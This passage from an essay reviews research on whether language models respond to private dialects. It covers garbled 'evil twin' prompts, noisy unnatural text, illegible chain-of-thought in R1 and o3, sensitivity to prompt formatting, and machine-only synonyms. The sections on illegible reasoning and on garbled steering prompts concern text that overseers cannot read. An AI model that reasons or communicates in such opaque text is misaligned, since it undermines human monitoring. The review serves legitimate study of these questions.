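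Nobody seems to have published a test like this, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of strange text.

### Text that models can interpret and people can't

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, used a computer search to find garbled prompts that make a model behave as it does with an English one. For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a prompt that begins "Produ bundcules" and ends "cation of stars efect", with some Cyrillic letters in between. They took replies d that the model had written to the English prompt p* and measured how much less likely the garbled prompt p made those replies:

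distance = average of [log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)]

A distance of 0 means that the model behaves identically with both prompts. The garbled prompt scored 4.4. GPT-4 tried to guess the prompt from the replies, and its sensible English question, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", was a much worse match at 16.3.

These prompts also work on models that weren't used to find them. Melamed and colleagues found 100 of them using Vicuna, a small open model, and tried them on other models. GPT-4 graded how faithful the answers were to the original request. It gave the top mark to 62 of its own answers, 75 from Google's Gemini Pro and only 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

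A model could still be relying on the recognizable words, since "stars" is right there in the prompt. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, looked at this more closely. They made noisy versions of short texts and asked questions about them in normal English. One set contained facts about invented companies and people, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and the other contained 100 easy maths problems. For comparison, they shuffled the words of the originals and added special characters. The averages below are for five models that they had not used to find the noisy texts, including GPT-4o:

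| Text given to the model | Invented facts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with special characters | 54% | 27% |
| Noisy version | 80% | 54% |

The models clearly got more from the noisy text than from shuffled English, but they did much worse than with the original, especially on the maths.

One of the problems is about Carly, who collects 7 starfish with 5 arms each and a seastar with 14. The noisy version still contains all of those names and numbers, scattered among scraps of code and phrases like "algebra dinner". Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their texts inevitably contain words from the originals. When they tried to keep those words out, the models performed much worse. They conclude that models pick out the relevant words, ignore most of the noise and use the question to work out how the words fit together.

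They also tried to show that keywords alone aren't enough. When they kept only the most influential 70% of the original tokens, Llama-3-70B solved 24% of the maths problems, compared with 75% for the noisy versions. However, the shortened problem they print as an example has lost the number 14, which makes it impossible to solve, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the noise means anything.

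So Fodor was right that models can use text that looks like nonsense to people. The unreadable shorthand that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2026 is even better evidence for him, because the models wrote it themselves when asked, as GPT-4 did with Shogtongue. But reading noisy or heavily abbreviated text doesn't require a separate language.

### Do models drift into private languages when they reason?

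A model that used a private language without being asked would be better evidence that one exists. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), by a researcher who posts as Jozdien, reported that these steps were often illegible in R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, suspected a technical fault and repeated the experiment with a different company running the model. R1 answered 100 hard science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored how illegible its reasoning was:

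| Company running R1 | Average illegibility | Scores of 7 or more | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (original) | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% |

The gibberish mostly vanished and the answers improved slightly. On the questions where Targon's version had been least legible, it got 78% wrong, while Novita's got 48% wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that R1 had found a better way to think than English.

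Jozdien called the result "pretty convincing" and accepted that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jozdien still thinks illegible reasoning might help a model reach the right answer, even if legible reasoning would help more, and the repeat doesn't rule that out.

OpenAI's o3 has also produced phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* doubts that this is an efficient code, since an efficient code probably wouldn't repeat a word. The commenter guesses that o3's writing drifted because nothing in its training kept it close to a human style. If so, the phrasing is a strange habit with no particular advantage over English.

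Legibility also depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning can look coherent and still skip steps that only a strong model can fill in. Nguyen found that GPT-3.5 couldn't use GPT-4's compressed conversations, perhaps because the older model was worse at filling such gaps.

### How much one token can change

Small changes to a prompt can have huge effects even in ordinary English. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and the punctuation after "Answer". They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The typical gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, but for one model the gap reached 76 points on one task. With GPT-3.5 and a larger set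 of formats, the typical gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

Newer models have the same problem. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the worked examples in an otherwise readable prompt. GPT-4o scored 78.6% on a broad multiple-choice exam when the separator was `@`, and 33.0% when it was `?`. Its average over 30 separators was 69.3%, so the question mark was an unusually bad choice.

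Some of these gaps come from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 different wordings. With a standard automatic scoring method, Gemma-2's accuracy on one science test ranged from 25% to 90%. When they had another model judge whether each answer was correct, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. Human graders found that 73% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 wordings, so the wording still mattered for about a quarter of them.

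A token with a large effect can be part of a dialect only if the effect is roughly the same each time. Otherwise, nobody could learn what the token means. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that a given phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every example in a task. On average, 54% of the variation in results came from the particular combination of phrasing and example, so a phrasing that helps with one question can hurt with another.

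Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, offer a way to test Fodor's comparison with basis vectors. They measure how much words affect a model's answer jointly, beyond what each does alone. If v is the model's score for the correct answer when it sees only the words in brackets, the interaction between words a and b is

I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

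The words in "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, interact strongly because neither suggests a beginner by itself. If the tokens of a good dialect worked like basis vectors, each controlling its own part of the output, their interactions should be close to zero. Someone could check this for the fragments of the shoggoth string.

Qin and colleagues tested ordinary multiple-choice questions rather than anything like that, but their results aren't encouraging. In their examples, after a trivial change such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", 60–80% of the important interactions changed sign or changed greatly in size, even when the model gave the same answer. Across 50 open models, larger ones were more stable. But two other groups, Sclar and colleagues and Su and colleagues, measured accuracy instead and found that size didn't solve the problem.

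Fodor gets some support from a direct comparison of strange text with English, which is the only way to show whether strange text has more leverage. Melamed and colleagues replaced the first six tokens of each prompt, one at a time, with a placeholder for an unknown token. This generally changed the model's behaviour more in the garbled prompts than in the English ones. The results contradicted a possibility they had considered, that a few recognizable words produced the garbled prompts' entire effect and the rest was padding.

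Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, suggest the more mundane explanation that English contains many spare words. They could delete 61% of the tokens from English prompts without changing the output, but only about a fifth from garbled ones. The English prompts were also about four times as long, so each token mattered less. The test of the shoggoth string therefore needs an English prompt of equal length.

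A prompt can break easily and still be hard to steer. Rakotonirina and colleagues found a few cases of the kind of control Fodor described. In one garbled prompt, changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" changed the output from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. But these place names have their ordinary meanings. Only about 3% of replacements changed a single word of the output, and the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new output word than to the old one in just 59% of those cases. The last token usually mattered most, as it also did in English.

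### Could people learn such a dialect?

Rakotonirina and colleagues also tried to judge by eye which tokens in the garbled prompts were important. They did fairly well. The tokens they marked as important typically had two substitutes that left the output unchanged, while those marked unimportant had 15. However, they could see the output while judging, and explaining a string afterwards is much easier than writing a new one that works.

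The closest thing to people learning a model's vocabulary from the model comes from Google DeepMind. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to Gemma, a small open model, and trained only the numbers that represent that word. The training examples paired requests for, say, a "[new word] answer" with single-sentence replies. Across seven behaviours trained this way, using the new word moved Gemma, on average, 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the examples.

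They then asked Gemma what the new words meant, although they had never trained it on definitions. A model will produce a definition even for a word that means nothing to it, so they tested each definition by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word. The definitions moved Gemma 83% of the way on average. The best single-word synonyms averaged 39%.

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was an odd one, "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's typical reply from 37 sentences to 4, though that model had never seen the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms".

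This is probably the best evidence for Fodor's idea in any of these studies. "Lack" is an existing word with a large effect that people wouldn't expect, and the researchers learned of it by asking the model. It works with different questions and in a second model, though both models are Google's and may have picked it up from similar training. But it is only one word, and asking for a short answer would have the same effect. The new words worked because researchers had put them into the model, whereas Fodor thought his dialects were already there.

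Duan and colleagues found that models, at least, can get better at reading noisy text. Four models trained on noisy maths problems solved 31.8% of new noisy problems, compared with 20.6% after training on the normal versions. This suggests that the noise has some regularity, though the models may just have got better at ignoring it. Nobody in the study tried learning to write the noisy text by hand.

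Fodor's claim that people could learn Shogtongue would be fairly easy to test. GPT-4 could write a guide to it, and volunteers could study the guide and then compress passages they had never seen. A second group would get no guide and abbreviate however they liked, using the same number of tokens. In new sessions, GPT-4 would then try to reconstruct the original passages from each group's versions. If it did equally well with both, the guide would not have helped, and Taelin's explanation would be enough.
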